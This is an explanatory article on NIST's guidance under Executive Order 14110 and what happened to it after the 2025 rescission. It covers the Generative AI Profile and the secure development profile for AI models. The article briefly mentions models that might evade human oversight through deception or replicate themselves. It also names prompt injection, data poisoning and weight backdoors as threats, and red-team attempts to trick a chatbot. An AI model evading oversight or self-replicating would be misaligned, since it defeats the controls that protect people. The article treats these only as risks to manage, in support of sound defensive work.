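# NIST's frontier AI guidance under Executive Order 14110 and what became of it after the 2025 rescission

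## What the 2023 order asked NIST to do

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on artificial intelligence (AI), on 30 October 2023. The order covered AI policy across the US federal government, from visas for researchers to biological weapons, and assigned much of the technical work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards laboratory within the Department of Commerce. It directed NIST to write guidance on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video, and on the most capable general-purpose models. Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, hours after taking office. By then, NIST had finished some of the documents and issued others only as drafts for public comment, but had not published the rest.

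### NIST and the force of its guidance

Congress founded NIST in 1901 because the country's measurement infrastructure lagged behind those of the United Kingdom and Germany, which made American industry less competitive (NIST, 2009). Its measurements and standards now underlie products as different as atomic clocks, computer chips and electronic health records. NIST is not a regulator. It does not enforce standards, according to *NIST*, a profile by the engineers' professional association IEEE, and a company does not break the law merely by ignoring a NIST document.

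NIST's guidance is voluntary, but a law, regulation or contract can require organizations to follow it. The duty then comes from the law or contract, not from NIST. *Executive Order 14110* (2023) opened several routes to such requirements. Section 4.3(a) told the Department of Homeland Security to incorporate NIST's existing AI risk framework into safety guidelines for operators of critical infrastructure, and then told White House officials to coordinate steps to "mandate such guidelines, or appropriate portions thereof". Section 4.5(d) told the council that writes federal purchasing rules to consider amending them in light of the Commerce Department's guidance on AI-generated content. Section 10.1(b)(iv) called for minimum risk practices that federal agencies would have to follow, drawn partly from the same NIST framework.

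Executive orders generally govern officials and agencies, and usually affect private individuals "only indirectly", according to a 1957 description that lawyers still widely accept (cited in Congressional Research Service, 2014). To have legal effect, an order must rest on the President's constitutional powers or on a power that Congress has delegated, and a later President can generally revoke it (Richards, *Executive Orders*, 2021). Biden could therefore tell the Commerce Secretary to produce guidelines by a certain date, but the order alone could not oblige companies to follow them. Where the order did reach companies directly, it relied on statutes. The reporting duties for AI developers relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the President powers over industry for national defence, and the proposed rules for cloud providers whose foreign customers train large models relied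 on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

Section 13(b) made the whole order "subject to the availability of appropriations", so it assigned NIST work without funding it. Section 13(c) ruled out any right enforceable against the government in court, so nobody could sue over a late or missing guideline. NIST also had its own statutory authority to write guidance, and it cited a statute alongside the order when it asked for public comment.

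### The AI Risk Management Framework

Several of the assignments built on the AI Risk Management Framework (NIST AI 100-1), which NIST had published in January 2023, nine months before the order. The framework is a guide for organisations that design, build, buy or use AI systems. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page describes it as "intended for voluntary use" and says that more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government contributed over 18 months. Its core has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Organisations govern by deciding who answers for AI risk and under what policies. They map by working out where and on whom a system will be used, and what could go wrong there. They measure by testing for those risks and tracking them, and manage by deciding which to deal with first and then acting. Each function divides into numbered outcomes.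 Those under "govern" include documented roles and lines of communication, risk training for staff, and executives who take responsibility for decisions about AI risk. The framework sets no limit on acceptable risk and leaves that judgement to the organisation. The online text (NIST, 2023) now carries a notice that a revision is under way. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

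### What counts as a dual-use foundation model

The framework covers all kinds of AI. The order introduced a narrower term, "dual-use foundation model", for the most capable models. Section 3(k) defines the term by a list of conditions, all of which a model must meet.

Under the order, a "dual-use foundation model" must be an AI model "trained on broad data", such as large mixed collections of text, code and images. It "generally uses self-supervision", meaning it learns by predicting missing or upcoming pieces of its data, without people labelling each example. It has "at least tens of billions of parameters", the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's outputs. It is also "applicable across a wide range of contexts". Most leading language models of 2023 met these conditions, whether or not they were dangerous.

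The last condition separates the dangerous ones. The model must perform at a high level, or be easy to modify so that it does, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or national public health or safety. The order gives three examples:

- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
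- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically, against a wide range of targets;
- allowing a model to evade human control or oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation".

The definition introduces its examples with "such as," so other serious risks could qualify. Its final sentence adds that a model counts even if its developer ships it with safeguards against the dangerous uses. A chatbot that refuses to discuss nerve agents is therefore still a dual-use foundation model if the model contains that knowledge. This makes sense given section 4.6, which names the removal of safeguards as a risk once a developer posts a model's weights on the internet.

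The definition is hard to apply. Testing is the only way to tell whether a model "substantially" lowers the barrier to a biological weapon, and the order supplies no measure for "substantially", "easily" or "serious". The definition also excludes a model with only a few billion parameters, even if it has the same dangerous skill. The order used thresholds of computing power as a stopgap for reporting, but for all other purposes the definition depended on evaluation methods that NIST was supposed to help create.

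### The assignments

The order assigns most of NIST's tasks to "the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the Director of" NIST, but it assigns the work on synthetic content and global standards to the Secretary alone. In its request for public comment that December, NIST (2023) described its role in that work as contributing to the Secretary's deliverables. The order sets its deadlines in days; the table gives the calendar dates.

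| Section | Task | Addressed to | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.1(a)(i)(A) | Companion to the AI Risk Management Framework for generative AI | NIST | 26 July 2024 |
| 4.1(a)(i)(B) | Companion to the Secure Software Development Framework for generative AI and dual-use foundation models | NIST | 26 July 2024 |
| 4.1(a)(i)(C) | Initiative to create guidance and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing AI capabilities, above all harmful ones | NIST | 26 July 2024 |
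| 4.1(a)(ii) | Guidelines that enable developers to carry out red-teaming tests | NIST | 26 July 2024 |
| 4.1(a)(ii)(A) | Guidelines on assessing and managing the safety, security and trustworthiness of dual-use foundation models | NIST | 26 July 2024 |
| 4.1(a)(ii)(B) | Testing environments, such as testbeds | NIST, with the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation | 26 July 2024 |
| 4.4(b)(ii) | Work with industry on screening orders for synthetic nucleic acids | NIST, with the White House science office | 27 April 2024 (to begin) |
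| 4.5(a) | Report on authenticating, labelling and detecting synthetic content | Commerce Secretary | 26 June 2024 |
| 4.5(b) | Guidance on the same subject | Commerce Secretary | 180 days after the report |
| 9(b) | Guidelines for agencies on evaluating differential privacy | NIST | 29 October 2024 |
| 10.1(d)(i) | Guidelines and tools to support agencies' own minimum risk practices | NIST | 90 days after the budget office's guidance |
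| 11(b) | Plan for global engagement on AI standards | Commerce Secretary | 26 July 2024 |

NIST had a supporting role in one other document, a playbook on AI in developing countries that section 11(c)(i) assigned to the State Department and the US Agency for International Development.

These provisions are worded differently, and they required different things by the deadline. NIST had to develop the two companion documents. One was to extend the Secure Software Development Framework, NIST's set of practices for writing software with fewer security flaws, to the building of AI models. For evaluations, the task was "launching an initiative to create guidance and benchmarks", which NIST could do with an announcement and a work plan, before finishing any benchmark. NIST had only to "initiate an effort" on nucleic acids, and it could choose between "coordinating or developing" guidelines for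 the safety of dual-use foundation models.

Red-teaming was the hardest of the July 2024 tasks. Section 3(d) defines it as structured testing to find weaknesses in an AI system, usually by dedicated teams that act as adversaries, and often under controlled conditions with the developer's help. NIST was to set out procedures for such tests, except for AI inside national security systems. Little about the practice was settled when NIST sought public comment in December 2023. It asked whether a red team should test the model, the wider system or a particular deployment, what mix of skills the team needed, in what order it should proceed, how a developer could let outsiders in without exposing its intellectual property, and whether small organisations could afford the exercise. *Response to RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* (2024), from Data & Society, a research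 institute that studies the social effects of technology, cited a warning by the House science committee that AI safety methods were contested and lacked scientific validity. NIST had about nine months to help develop practices for red-teaming, although a standards body normally codifies practices that already work.

The order defined a testbed as a facility or mechanism equipped for rigorous, transparent and repeatable testing. It asked NIST to help make testbeds available to developers in general. Section 4.1(b) gave the Energy Department the separate and more sensitive job of building its own tools and testbeds to check whether models could produce nuclear, chemical, biological or infrastructure threats.

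The nucleic acid task concerned companies that make DNA and RNA to order. Screening means checking both the requested sequence and the customer, and the order's stated reason for it was that AI could substantially increase the risk of misuse. The White House science office was to write the overall framework. NIST was to work with industry on technical specifications, safe handling of databases of dangerous sequences, implementation guides, and ways to check that a provider complies. Providers' use of NIST's products was voluntary, and the order described them as "for possible use". However, section 4.4(b)(iii) would have made federal money for life-science research conditional on buying from providers that followed the science office's framework. That framework was supposed to inform NIST's effort, but both had the same deadline.

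For synthetic content, the report had to cover tracing where content came from, labelling AI output (for example with watermarks, which are hard-to-remove signals inside it) and detecting unlabelled output. It also had to cover ways to stop generative AI from producing child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. Guidance would follow the report, and the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, would then tell agencies how to label their own content. If every step had been on schedule, the instructions to agencies would have been due in June 2025, five months after the rescission. The Secretary also had to send the President a progress report on the global standards plan 180 days after the plan was finished. The plan was finished on 26 July 2024, so the report was due on 22 January 2025, two days after Trump cancelled the order.

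Differential privacy is a mathematical technique for publishing statistics about a group while limiting what anyone can learn about a single member, usually by adding a measured amount of random noise. Vendors can claim to provide this protection but implement it badly. NIST's guidelines were meant to help agencies judge such claims by describing the factors that matter and common ways the protection fails in practice.

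Section 10.1(d)(i) of the order also required NIST to support agencies' own AI risk practices. The nine-item list of responsibilities on NIST's *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* page omits this task, but NIST's request for comment mentions it among those the agency was handling separately. The Office of Management and Budget had 150 days to issue binding guidance on agencies' use of AI, including minimum practices for systems that affect people's rights or safety. The order's suggested practices included checking data quality, giving notice that AI is in use, monitoring systems after deployment and offering human review of adverse decisions. NIST then had 90 days to supply guidelines and tools for carrying out the minimum practices.

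### Model reporting, a task for the Commerce Secretary

The order made the Secretary of Commerce, not NIST, responsible for its best-known demand on AI companies, a reporting requirement. Under Section 4.2(a), the Secretary had to require reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. The companies had to report their training activities and how they protected them, who owned and held the model weights and how they protected those, and the results of red-teaming, along with any steps taken to reduce the risks found. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report.

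NIST came in through the red-teaming results. Under section 4.2(a)(i)(C), companies were to report how their models performed in tests "based on guidance developed by NIST" under section 4.1(a)(ii). A voluntary guideline would thereby have become the yardstick for a compulsory report. But the reporting requirement was due within 90 days, by 28 January 2024, and the guidelines only six months later, so the order included an interim rule. Until NIST's guidance existed, companies had to disclose the results of any red-teaming they had carried out on four subjects:

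- whether the model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons;
- the discovery of software vulnerabilities and the development of exploits for them;
- the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events;
- the possibility that the model could replicate or spread itself.

The interim wording covered only tests that a company had chosen to run. It is less clear whether the permanent wording would have required companies to test. Neither version set a passing standard or let the government stop a release. If NIST never produced the guidelines, the weaker interim rule would stay in place.

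### Who was to do the work

According to NIST's *Department of Commerce to Undertake Key Responsibilities* (2023), the Commerce Department divided its share of the order among NIST, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, and the Patent and Trademark Office. Within NIST, much of the work went to the US AI Safety Institute, which the order does not mention. The department announced the institute on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was attending an international summit on AI safety in Britain. The department's announcement, *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), said the institute would lead the government's efforts on AI safety and trust, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models". It would facilitate standards for the safety, security and testing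 of models, develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and provide places where researchers could test for emerging risks. It would also support the department's responsibilities under the order and work with sister institutes abroad, starting with the British one.

A day later NIST (2023) called for outside organisations to join a consortium that would help the institute develop ways of evaluating AI systems. On 7 February 2024, when 100 of the 270 days had already passed, Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly as director and Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer (NIST, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*). The institute took charge of the guidelines on dual-use foundation models and published the draft on its own pages, while NIST published the two companion documents as part of its wider AI programme.

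The institute became CAISI in June 2025 and CAISSI in autumn 2026. That autumn, agencies were also replacing "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" under a September order, as Giella reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). By November 2026, the institute was a tiny division with no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

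## The Generative AI Profile, July 2024

NIST published the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1) on 26 July 2024, the deadline set by the 2023 order. Its formal title begins with the name of the framework it accompanies, so NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) refers to the profile, and the framework itself dates from 2023. The profile lists twelve risks of generative AI and 212 suggested actions to address them. Like the framework, it is voluntary.

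### How the profile extends the framework

In NIST's usage, a profile applies the framework to one setting, application or technology. This one follows the framework's numbered outcomes, which NIST calls subcategories. One of them, GOVERN 1.7, is having procedures to retire AI systems safely. The profile repeats that outcome and adds steps specific to generative AI. NIST suggests that organisations make sure they can switch off a generative AI system when necessary, and that before retiring one they consider possible data leaks, other systems that depend on it, and users' emotional attachment to it.

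The profile covers generative AI in every industry, and NIST encourages organisations to keep using the general framework alongside it. It has actions for only 49 of the framework's subcategories. This selection reflects the work of a public working group, which had more than 2,500 members according to a Commerce Department release reposted in EACCNY's *U.S. Department of Commerce Announces New Actions*. The group covered governance, testing before deployment, disclosure of incidents, and content provenance (records of where a piece of content came from and how it has changed). More than 30 of the profile's 212 actions mention provenance.

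NIST also restricted the profile to risks for which evidence already existed in 2024, leaving out "speculative risks that may potentially arise in more advanced, future GAI [generative AI] systems." This choice largely determines how useful the profile is to developers of the most capable models.

### The twelve risks

NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. It lists the twelve risks alphabetically and does not rank them by either measure.

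Two of them match dangers that the 2023 order used to define a dual-use foundation model. The first is "CBRN information or capabilities" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). A language model could collect and explain scattered public knowledge for people without scientific training. NIST judged this danger small at the time. Recent studies had found that language models gave "minimal assistance beyond traditional search engine queries" to someone planning a biological attack, and making a weapon would still take expertise, materials and infrastructure. NIST added that specialised design tools, trained on chemical or biological data, might extend an attacker's abilities more than chatbots could.

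The second is information security. Generative AI can help attackers, and NIST cited reports that language models could already find some vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. Attackers can also target the models themselves by hiding instructions in a web page or document that a model will read (prompt injection), corrupting its training data (data poisoning), or stealing its weights.

The order's third example was a model that evades human control through deception. No category in the profile corresponds to it.

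The other ten risks mostly concern content, society and business:

- Confabulation: false statements that a system presents with confidence, often called hallucinations.
- Dangerous, violent or hateful content: incitement, threats, encouragement of self-harm or crime, and hateful or stereotyping material.
- Data privacy: leaks of personal information from training data, and inferences about people from scattered facts, whether or not they are correct.
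- Environmental impacts: the energy use and carbon emissions of training and running models.
- Harmful bias or homogenisation: stereotyped output, worse performance for some groups or languages, and output that is too uniform.
- Human-AI configuration: people trusting a system too much, avoiding it without good reason, or becoming emotionally entangled with it.
- Information integrity: easier production of false or misleading content, by accident or on purpose.
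- Intellectual property: unauthorised copying of protected work, and exposure of trade secrets.
- Obscene, degrading or abusive content: synthetic child sexual abuse material and intimate images of adults without their consent.
- Value chain and component integration: third-party data, models and software whose origin or quality the buyer cannot check.

The categories overlap. In a footnote, NIST also groups them into malfunctions, misuse by people and harms to society, and puts data privacy in all three.

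### How an action works: the case of a chatbot

Each action has an identifier, a short description and a list of the risks it addresses. Below each group of actions, NIST lists the kinds of work the actions are relevant to, such as AI development or procurement.

In the identifier GV-3.2-003, "GV" stands for govern, 3.2 is the subcategory on roles and responsibilities for using and overseeing AI, and 003 marks the third action in that subcategory. The action is to define acceptable-use policies, including "criteria for the kinds of queries GAI applications should refuse to respond to". It addresses one risk, human-AI configuration, and applies to AI design work.

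Suppose an electricity supplier licenses a language model and puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about bills. The supplier did not build the model, so it must first decide whether its work counts as "AI design". It probably does, since the supplier chooses the chatbot's instructions, interface and source documents. The supplier then writes a policy that lets the chatbot explain a tariff but requires it to refuse to advise on rewiring a meter and to pass customers who cannot pay to a member of staff. NIST does not provide a list of forbidden topics, so the supplier has to decide on them itself.

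A written policy does not guarantee that the chatbot will follow it. Other actions in the profile cover testing and daily operation:

| Action | Function | What the supplier might do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MP-5.1-003 | Map | Decide whether and how to tell customers that they are talking to an AI system |
| MS-2.5-003 | Measure | Check, before and after launch, that the tariffs and rules the chatbot cites are real |
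| MS-2.6-007 | Measure | Try regularly to trick the chatbot into answering forbidden questions |
| MG-4.3-002 | Manage | Keep a record of wrong answers and near misses |
| MG-2.4-004 | Manage | Decide in advance what would make it switch the chatbot off |

By the end, the supplier has a policy, test results and a plan for failures, but no external standard for judging the results. If the chatbot misquotes one tariff in every 200 answers, the supplier must decide whether that is acceptable. Action GV-1.3-002 recommends minimum performance thresholds but does not suggest any values.

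### From the April draft to the final text

NIST released a public draft on 29 April 2024 and accepted comments until 2 June (NIST, 2024). It lists about 80 submissions, including ones from Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, from AI safety groups such as METR and Apollo Research, from the music industry, and from Tennessee's attorney general together with 13 states. NIST's editorial board approved the final version on 25 July, less than eight weeks after comments closed.

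The main change was a cut in the number of actions, from more than 400 in the draft, according to the Commerce Department's release, to 212 in the final version. The draft probably had 12 risk categories, though the release gave the number as 13. Hogan Lovells' *Mitigating Generative AI Risks*, a law firm's summary, and SIIA (2024), from a trade association for software and information companies, both count 12, and SIIA (2024) names them all. NIST seems to have kept all 12 but changed some of the names. It dropped the first word of "Toxicity, Bias, and Homogenization" and moved hateful content to the category for dangerous and violent material.

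An appendix to SIIA's letter gives some idea of where the cuts fell, because it lists by identifier the draft actions that the association wanted NIST to refine. The highest numbers in that list show the least that each subcategory can have contained:

| Subcategory | Subject | Actions in the draft | Actions in the final text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MEASURE 1.1 | Choosing how to measure risks | At least 19 | 9 |
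| MEASURE 2.7 | Security and resilience | At least 21 | 9 |
| MEASURE 2.8 | Transparency and accountability | At least 13 | 4 |
| MEASURE 2.10 | Privacy | At least 14 | 3 |

The actions NIST removed included MP-4.1-012, which called for organisations to make their results reproducible, partly by sharing data "publicly or privately". SIIA had objected that this could create security risks and expose valuable intellectual property.

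NIST also dropped the "foundational" label. The draft had applied it to some subcategories and told organisations to treat the actions in them as a minimum. SIIA counted more than 315 such actions, most of the document, and argued that they could not all be necessary for every system and every company. It asked for more help in setting priorities. The final profile is shorter than the draft, but NIST did not replace the label with another ranking, so organisations cannot tell from it which actions to take first.

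NIST does not appear to have explained the cuts. Its announcement of the final version, *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools*, mentions "just over 200 actions" but not the earlier number. Complaints about the burden are a likely reason, but NIST may also have been removing duplicates.

Commenters had mixed success with their other requests:

- SIIA wanted NIST to connect the new risks to the framework's existing characteristics of trustworthy AI, such as safety and reliability. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, made a similar request: EPIC (2024) recommended treating generative AI risks as extensions of the general ones. The final text names the relevant characteristics under each risk, but keeps the separate list of twelve.
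- SIIA also asked NIST to separate the duties of companies that develop models from those of companies that deploy them, and to write guidance for small firms. The final text leaves organisations to work out which actions apply to them, and the action tables make no special provision for small firms.
- SIIA had doubts about the many actions on content provenance, because the technology was immature and lacked common standards. Many of these actions remain.
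- The software industry group BSA wanted developers to have full legal use of training data, including copyrighted material (BSA (2024)). NIST took no side on what copyright law allows. It noted that the question was still under legal debate and told organisations to check their training data for intellectual property risks.
- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of AI smarter than humans, asked for a category on misalignment. MIRI's *Comments on NIST AI RMF* (2024) defines this as a system's objectives or behaviour departing from human values, intentions or expectations. NIST did not add one.

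### Criticism of the profile

Even after the cuts, the action tables fill 34 pages, and a small business receives the same list as OpenAI. NIST responds that an organisation does not have to take every action and can choose those that suit its situation, focusing on the most likely and most severe harms. That works for a company with a risk department, but a company without one may need the profile because it cannot make those choices without help.

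Supporters mostly praised the direction of the work and NIST's process. Gamboa (2024), in *Credo AI's Comments on NIST’s Risk Management Framework GenAI Profile*, called the draft a "significant step towards concrete and actionable" guidance, though Credo AI sells AI governance software and benefits when companies adopt such frameworks. The advocacy group Public Knowledge strongly supported NIST's open, consensus-driven process (Garcia (2024), in *Comments of Public Knowledge*). Tech Policy Press' *NIST Unveils Draft Guidance Reports Following Biden's AI Executive Order* was less enthusiastic, describing the four drafts NIST released that April as "substantial but incremental".

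A second weakness is that few of the actions have a measurable result. Many consist of establishing a policy, documenting a process or reviewing a system, all of which a company can do badly. NIST acknowledged part of the problem when it described the science of AI measurement and safety as generally immature and warned that existing tests might not reflect real use. A model that passes a professional licensing exam, for example, may still be unreliable in that profession. NIST had good reason to leave out precise thresholds, which could have given false confidence in 2024. But without them, the profile is a weak basis for judging compliance with any law or contract that refers to it, because two companies could follow the same action and end up with very different levels of safety.

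The profile also offers little guidance on the most capable models. About 30 actions address chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, compared with more than 70 for information integrity. Some of the 30 are substantial. NIST advises developers to plan tests for dangerous weapons and hacking capabilities before they build a highly capable model, and to prepare to halt development if the risk becomes unacceptable. It also advises them to involve national security professionals where necessary and to protect whistleblowers. However, it does not specify which tests to run or what result should stop a project.

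An anonymous commenter in the online forum discussion *NIST seeks comments on draft AI guidance documents* also thought NIST was too relaxed about biological weapons. The commenter objected to the draft's use of a RAND study that had found no added danger beyond web search. According to the commenter, the finding applied only to models that people access through a developer's interface. The distinction matters because users who can download a model's weights may be able to remove its safeguards.

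In NIST's defence, the profile was for all organisations that use generative AI, and NIST promised to add risks as evidence appeared. On the same day, it published draft misuse-risk guidelines specifically for developers of foundation models. But the draft guidelines dealt only with people who deliberately use a model to cause harm, and the profile had no category for a model that acts against its developer's intentions without such a person involved. MIRI had asked NIST to cover that case.

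### Misinformation, bias and environmental impact

In 2025, the White House instructed NIST to revise its framework, naming misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. The instruction did not mention the profile, but the profile has material on each of these subjects or a closely related one.

The Generative AI Profile covers misinformation mainly in section 2.8, on information integrity. There NIST distinguishes misinformation, which people may spread by accident, from disinformation, which they spread to deceive. Its example is a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon that briefly moved the stock market. Action MS-1.1-002 recommends tools that can identify patterns associated with misinformation, and action MG-2.2-005 recommends checking a system's output for it.

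In Section 2.6, on bias, NIST notes that image generators asked for pictures of chief executives, doctors, lawyers or judges show too few women, people from racial minorities and people with disabilities. The five actions under MEASURE 2.11 include testing a system's performance across demographic groups and checking training data for gaps. Action MP-1.2-001 calls for risk teams with a range of demographic groups and lived experiences, and an appendix recommends demographically diverse red teams.

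The environmental material is much shorter. Section 2.5 includes an estimate that training one large language model can emit as much carbon as 300 return flights between New York and San Francisco, along with a caution that no agreed method exists for estimating such impacts. Only four actions carry the environmental tag, including measuring energy and water use and checking whether carbon offset programmes work. The phrase "climate change" does not appear in section 2.5 or in these actions.

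More than half of the 212 actions carry a tag for information integrity, bias or the environment. A revision would have to remove fewer than that, because many of the information integrity actions concern provenance records, which are also useful against fraud and in copyright disputes. Some of the disputed language comes from the framework itself. The profile reproduces the framework's subcategories above its actions, and one of them, MAP 1.2, says that the people who assess an AI system's context should "reflect demographic diversity". If NIST changed that wording in the framework, the profile would no longer match it.

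## The secure development profile for AI models, July 2024

On 26 July 2024, the same day as the Generative AI Profile, NIST published the secure development profile (NIST SP 800-218A). It covers only security, which is one of twelve risks in the Generative AI Profile. The document, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), adds practices specific to AI models to NIST's existing practices for writing secure software. It cites the 2023 order as the reason for the work, but a statute, the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, as the authority for it.

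### The framework for ordinary software

The existing practices come from the Secure Software Development Framework (NIST SP 800-218). NIST issued version 1.1 in February 2022, following an executive order on cybersecurity from the year before. Souppaya, Scarfone and Dodson (2022), in *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.1*, drew on established standards to describe 19 practices, which they divided into 42 tasks and four groups:

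- Prepare the organisation (PO): set security requirements, assign roles, train staff and secure the computers that developers use.
- Protect the software (PS): prevent theft of and tampering with code, let customers check that a release is genuine, and archive each release.
- Produce well-secured software (PW): design, write, review and test the software so that it has few flaws, and ship it with safe default settings.
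- Respond to vulnerabilities (RV): look for flaws that remain after release, fix them and find out what caused them.

Each task describes a result and leaves the method to the organisation. The 2022 framework does not rank the tasks.

The AI profile keeps all 42 tasks, with small changes to a few, and adds six. Most tasks also carry notes on AI, which NIST labels as recommendations (R), considerations (C) or plain information (N), so PS.1.3.R4 is the fourth recommendation under task PS.1.3. Ten of the original tasks have no AI notes. NIST also gives each task a priority, with 21 high, 22 medium and five low. These priorities are a starting point that organisations can change. The final Generative AI Profile does not offer one.

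### New tasks for weights, data and monitoring

A model's behaviour depends largely on its weights, which are set during training. Reviewers can read the human-written code that determines what ordinary software does, but they cannot find a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that an attacker can trigger) by reading billions of weights. An attacker who changes the training data can therefore change the model's behaviour without touching the code. Booth and colleagues describe the boundary between code and data as blurred, and most of the new tasks extend existing protections for code to data.

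Task PS.1.3 is to "Protect all model weights and configuration parameter data from unauthorized access and modification." The closest task in the ordinary framework, PS.1.1, covers only forms of code, so a company could arguably follow it without protecting its weights. NIST recommends storing weights apart from training data and giving access only to people and programs that need it. It also recommends measures in proportion to the risk, such as encryption, approval by more than one person, and computers with no network connection. In a note under PS.1.1, NIST suggests that developers consider barring all human access to the weights. Another new task, PS.1.2, is to protect training and testing data in a similar way.

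Task PW.3.1 is to "Analyze data for signs of data poisoning, bias, homogeneity, and tampering" before using it to train or test a model. The ordinary framework has no equivalent, because it treats data mainly as something that finished software will handle. (Older documents may use the number PW.3.1 for a task about third-party software, which NIST moved elsewhere in 2022.) Under PW.3.2, developers record the origin of their data when they know it and list the data whose origin is unknown. Under PW.3.3, they include adversarial samples (inputs built to fool the model) in training and testing.

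Task PO.5.3 is to "Continuously monitor software execution performance and behavior in software development environments". In 2022, Souppaya and colleagues listed continuous monitoring only as one example of how to secure a development environment. The profile makes it a separate, high-priority task and applies it to any component that holds a model, its weights or its training data. The monitoring tools should raise an alert when activity around a model passes a risk threshold, for instance when an account that normally reads a few files starts copying the weights. NIST does not suggest a threshold.

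Several of the older tasks also mean more when the product is a model:

| Task | For ordinary software | For AI models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PW.2.1, design review | An independent expert, an automated check, or both | Both |
| PS.3.2, provenance | Keep and share records of the origin of each component | Include the training libraries and pipelines, and consider disclosing where the data came from |
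| PW.4.4, third-party components | Check that they meet the organisation's requirements | Verify and scan acquired models and datasets before using them |
| PW.8.2, testing | Test the software and record the results | Test again after retraining or adding new data sources |
| RV.2.2, response to flaws | Decide how to deal with each flaw | Also decide when to stop using a model or return to an earlier version |

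### Producers and acquirers

NIST wrote the profile for three kinds of organisation. An AI model producer develops its own generative AI or dual-use foundation model. An AI system producer builds software that uses such a model, and an AI system acquirer buys a product or service that contains one. An organisation may have more than one of these roles.

Booth and colleagues expect these parties to share responsibility for the profile's tasks, which it does not assign to any of them. They suggest that the acquirer agree with the producers on who will perform each task and how each party will attest that it has done so. In federal purchasing, that agreement would take the form of contract clauses. This approach suits an industry with many business arrangements, but it favours the party with more bargaining power. A small agency office is unlikely to persuade a large AI developer to attest to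 48 tasks.

IBM had raised this problem with the draft. It wanted NIST to set out the roles of model producers, system producers and acquirers across the profile's practices (Livesay, 2024, *IBM to NIST*). BSA (2024) asked more narrowly that NIST acknowledge how different roles and settings would affect its advice on reporting security problems. On reporting, the final text has a short note explaining that the "users" who should know how to report problems are system producers and acquirers, but it has no column showing which party should do what.

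### An example: an open-weight model sold to an agency

Suppose a software company wants to sell a federal agency a program that drafts replies to letters about benefits. The company downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights. It then fine-tunes the model, training it further on a smaller set of examples, using 50,000 old letters and replies that the agency has supplied.

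The agency is the acquirer and the original developer is a model producer. The company is a system producer, but it also has to do some of a model producer's work because NIST counts fine-tuning as AI model development.

Under PW.4.4, the company should first check the model it downloads. Google's *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* describes several models from 2023 and early 2024 that were dangerous code disguised as safe models. Some model file formats can run code as soon as someone opens the file, so the company should scan it before loading it. The company should also check that the file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, matches the one the developer published. A match shows that the company has the developer's file, but not that the developer trained the model on clean data. If the developer has not disclosed its data, the company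 can only record the data's origin as unknown, as PW.3.2 allows.

The company has more control over the letters. It checks them for tampering (PW.3.1) and restricts access to them (PS.1.2). The letters contain personal details that the fine-tuned model might repeat, so the company should follow a recommendation under PS.3.2 and decide whether to limit the model to people already allowed to see the letters. After fine-tuning, it stores the new weights apart from the letters (PS.1.3), scans the model for malware and backdoors (PW.7.2) and tests it (PW.8.2). If the agency sends 10,000 more letters the following year and the company trains on them, it has to test the model again.

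The company and the agency then agree on who does what. The original developer is probably not a party to that agreement, since the company just downloaded its model. The agency can ask the company to attest to the scanning, the fine-tuning and the tests, but nobody may be willing to attest to the original training, which did the most to shape the model.

Suppose that six months later a researcher finds a backdoor in the original model. The company could often fix ordinary software by correcting the faulty lines and sending out an update, but a model may need retraining. NIST advises organisations to account for the time and expense of rebuilding (RV.2.2). Every version of the product inherits the same weights, so going back to an earlier one would not remove the backdoor. The company would need a different base model or a repaired one, and in the meantime the agency might have to switch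 the program off. NIST suggests preparing for this by having another way to continue the work, which here would probably mean staff writing the replies themselves.

### Comments on the draft

The public draft came out alongside the draft Generative AI Profile but drew far fewer comments. NIST (2024) lists more than two dozen submissions from large developers such as Google and OpenAI, security firms, the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, and the AI safety organisations Conjecture and Control AI.

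BSA supported the flexible, risk-based approach but wanted changes to the advice on tracking data provenance and on reverting to earlier models. NIST kept both subjects in the final text, although it conceded that developers cannot always verify where data came from. In December 2025, after a new executive order directed it to update the underlying software framework, NIST released a draft of the next version, *SSDF Version 1.2* (2025). In its comments on the draft, BSA objected to the duty in PS.3.2 to "share" provenance data and proposed "make available" instead, so that companies could control who saw it.

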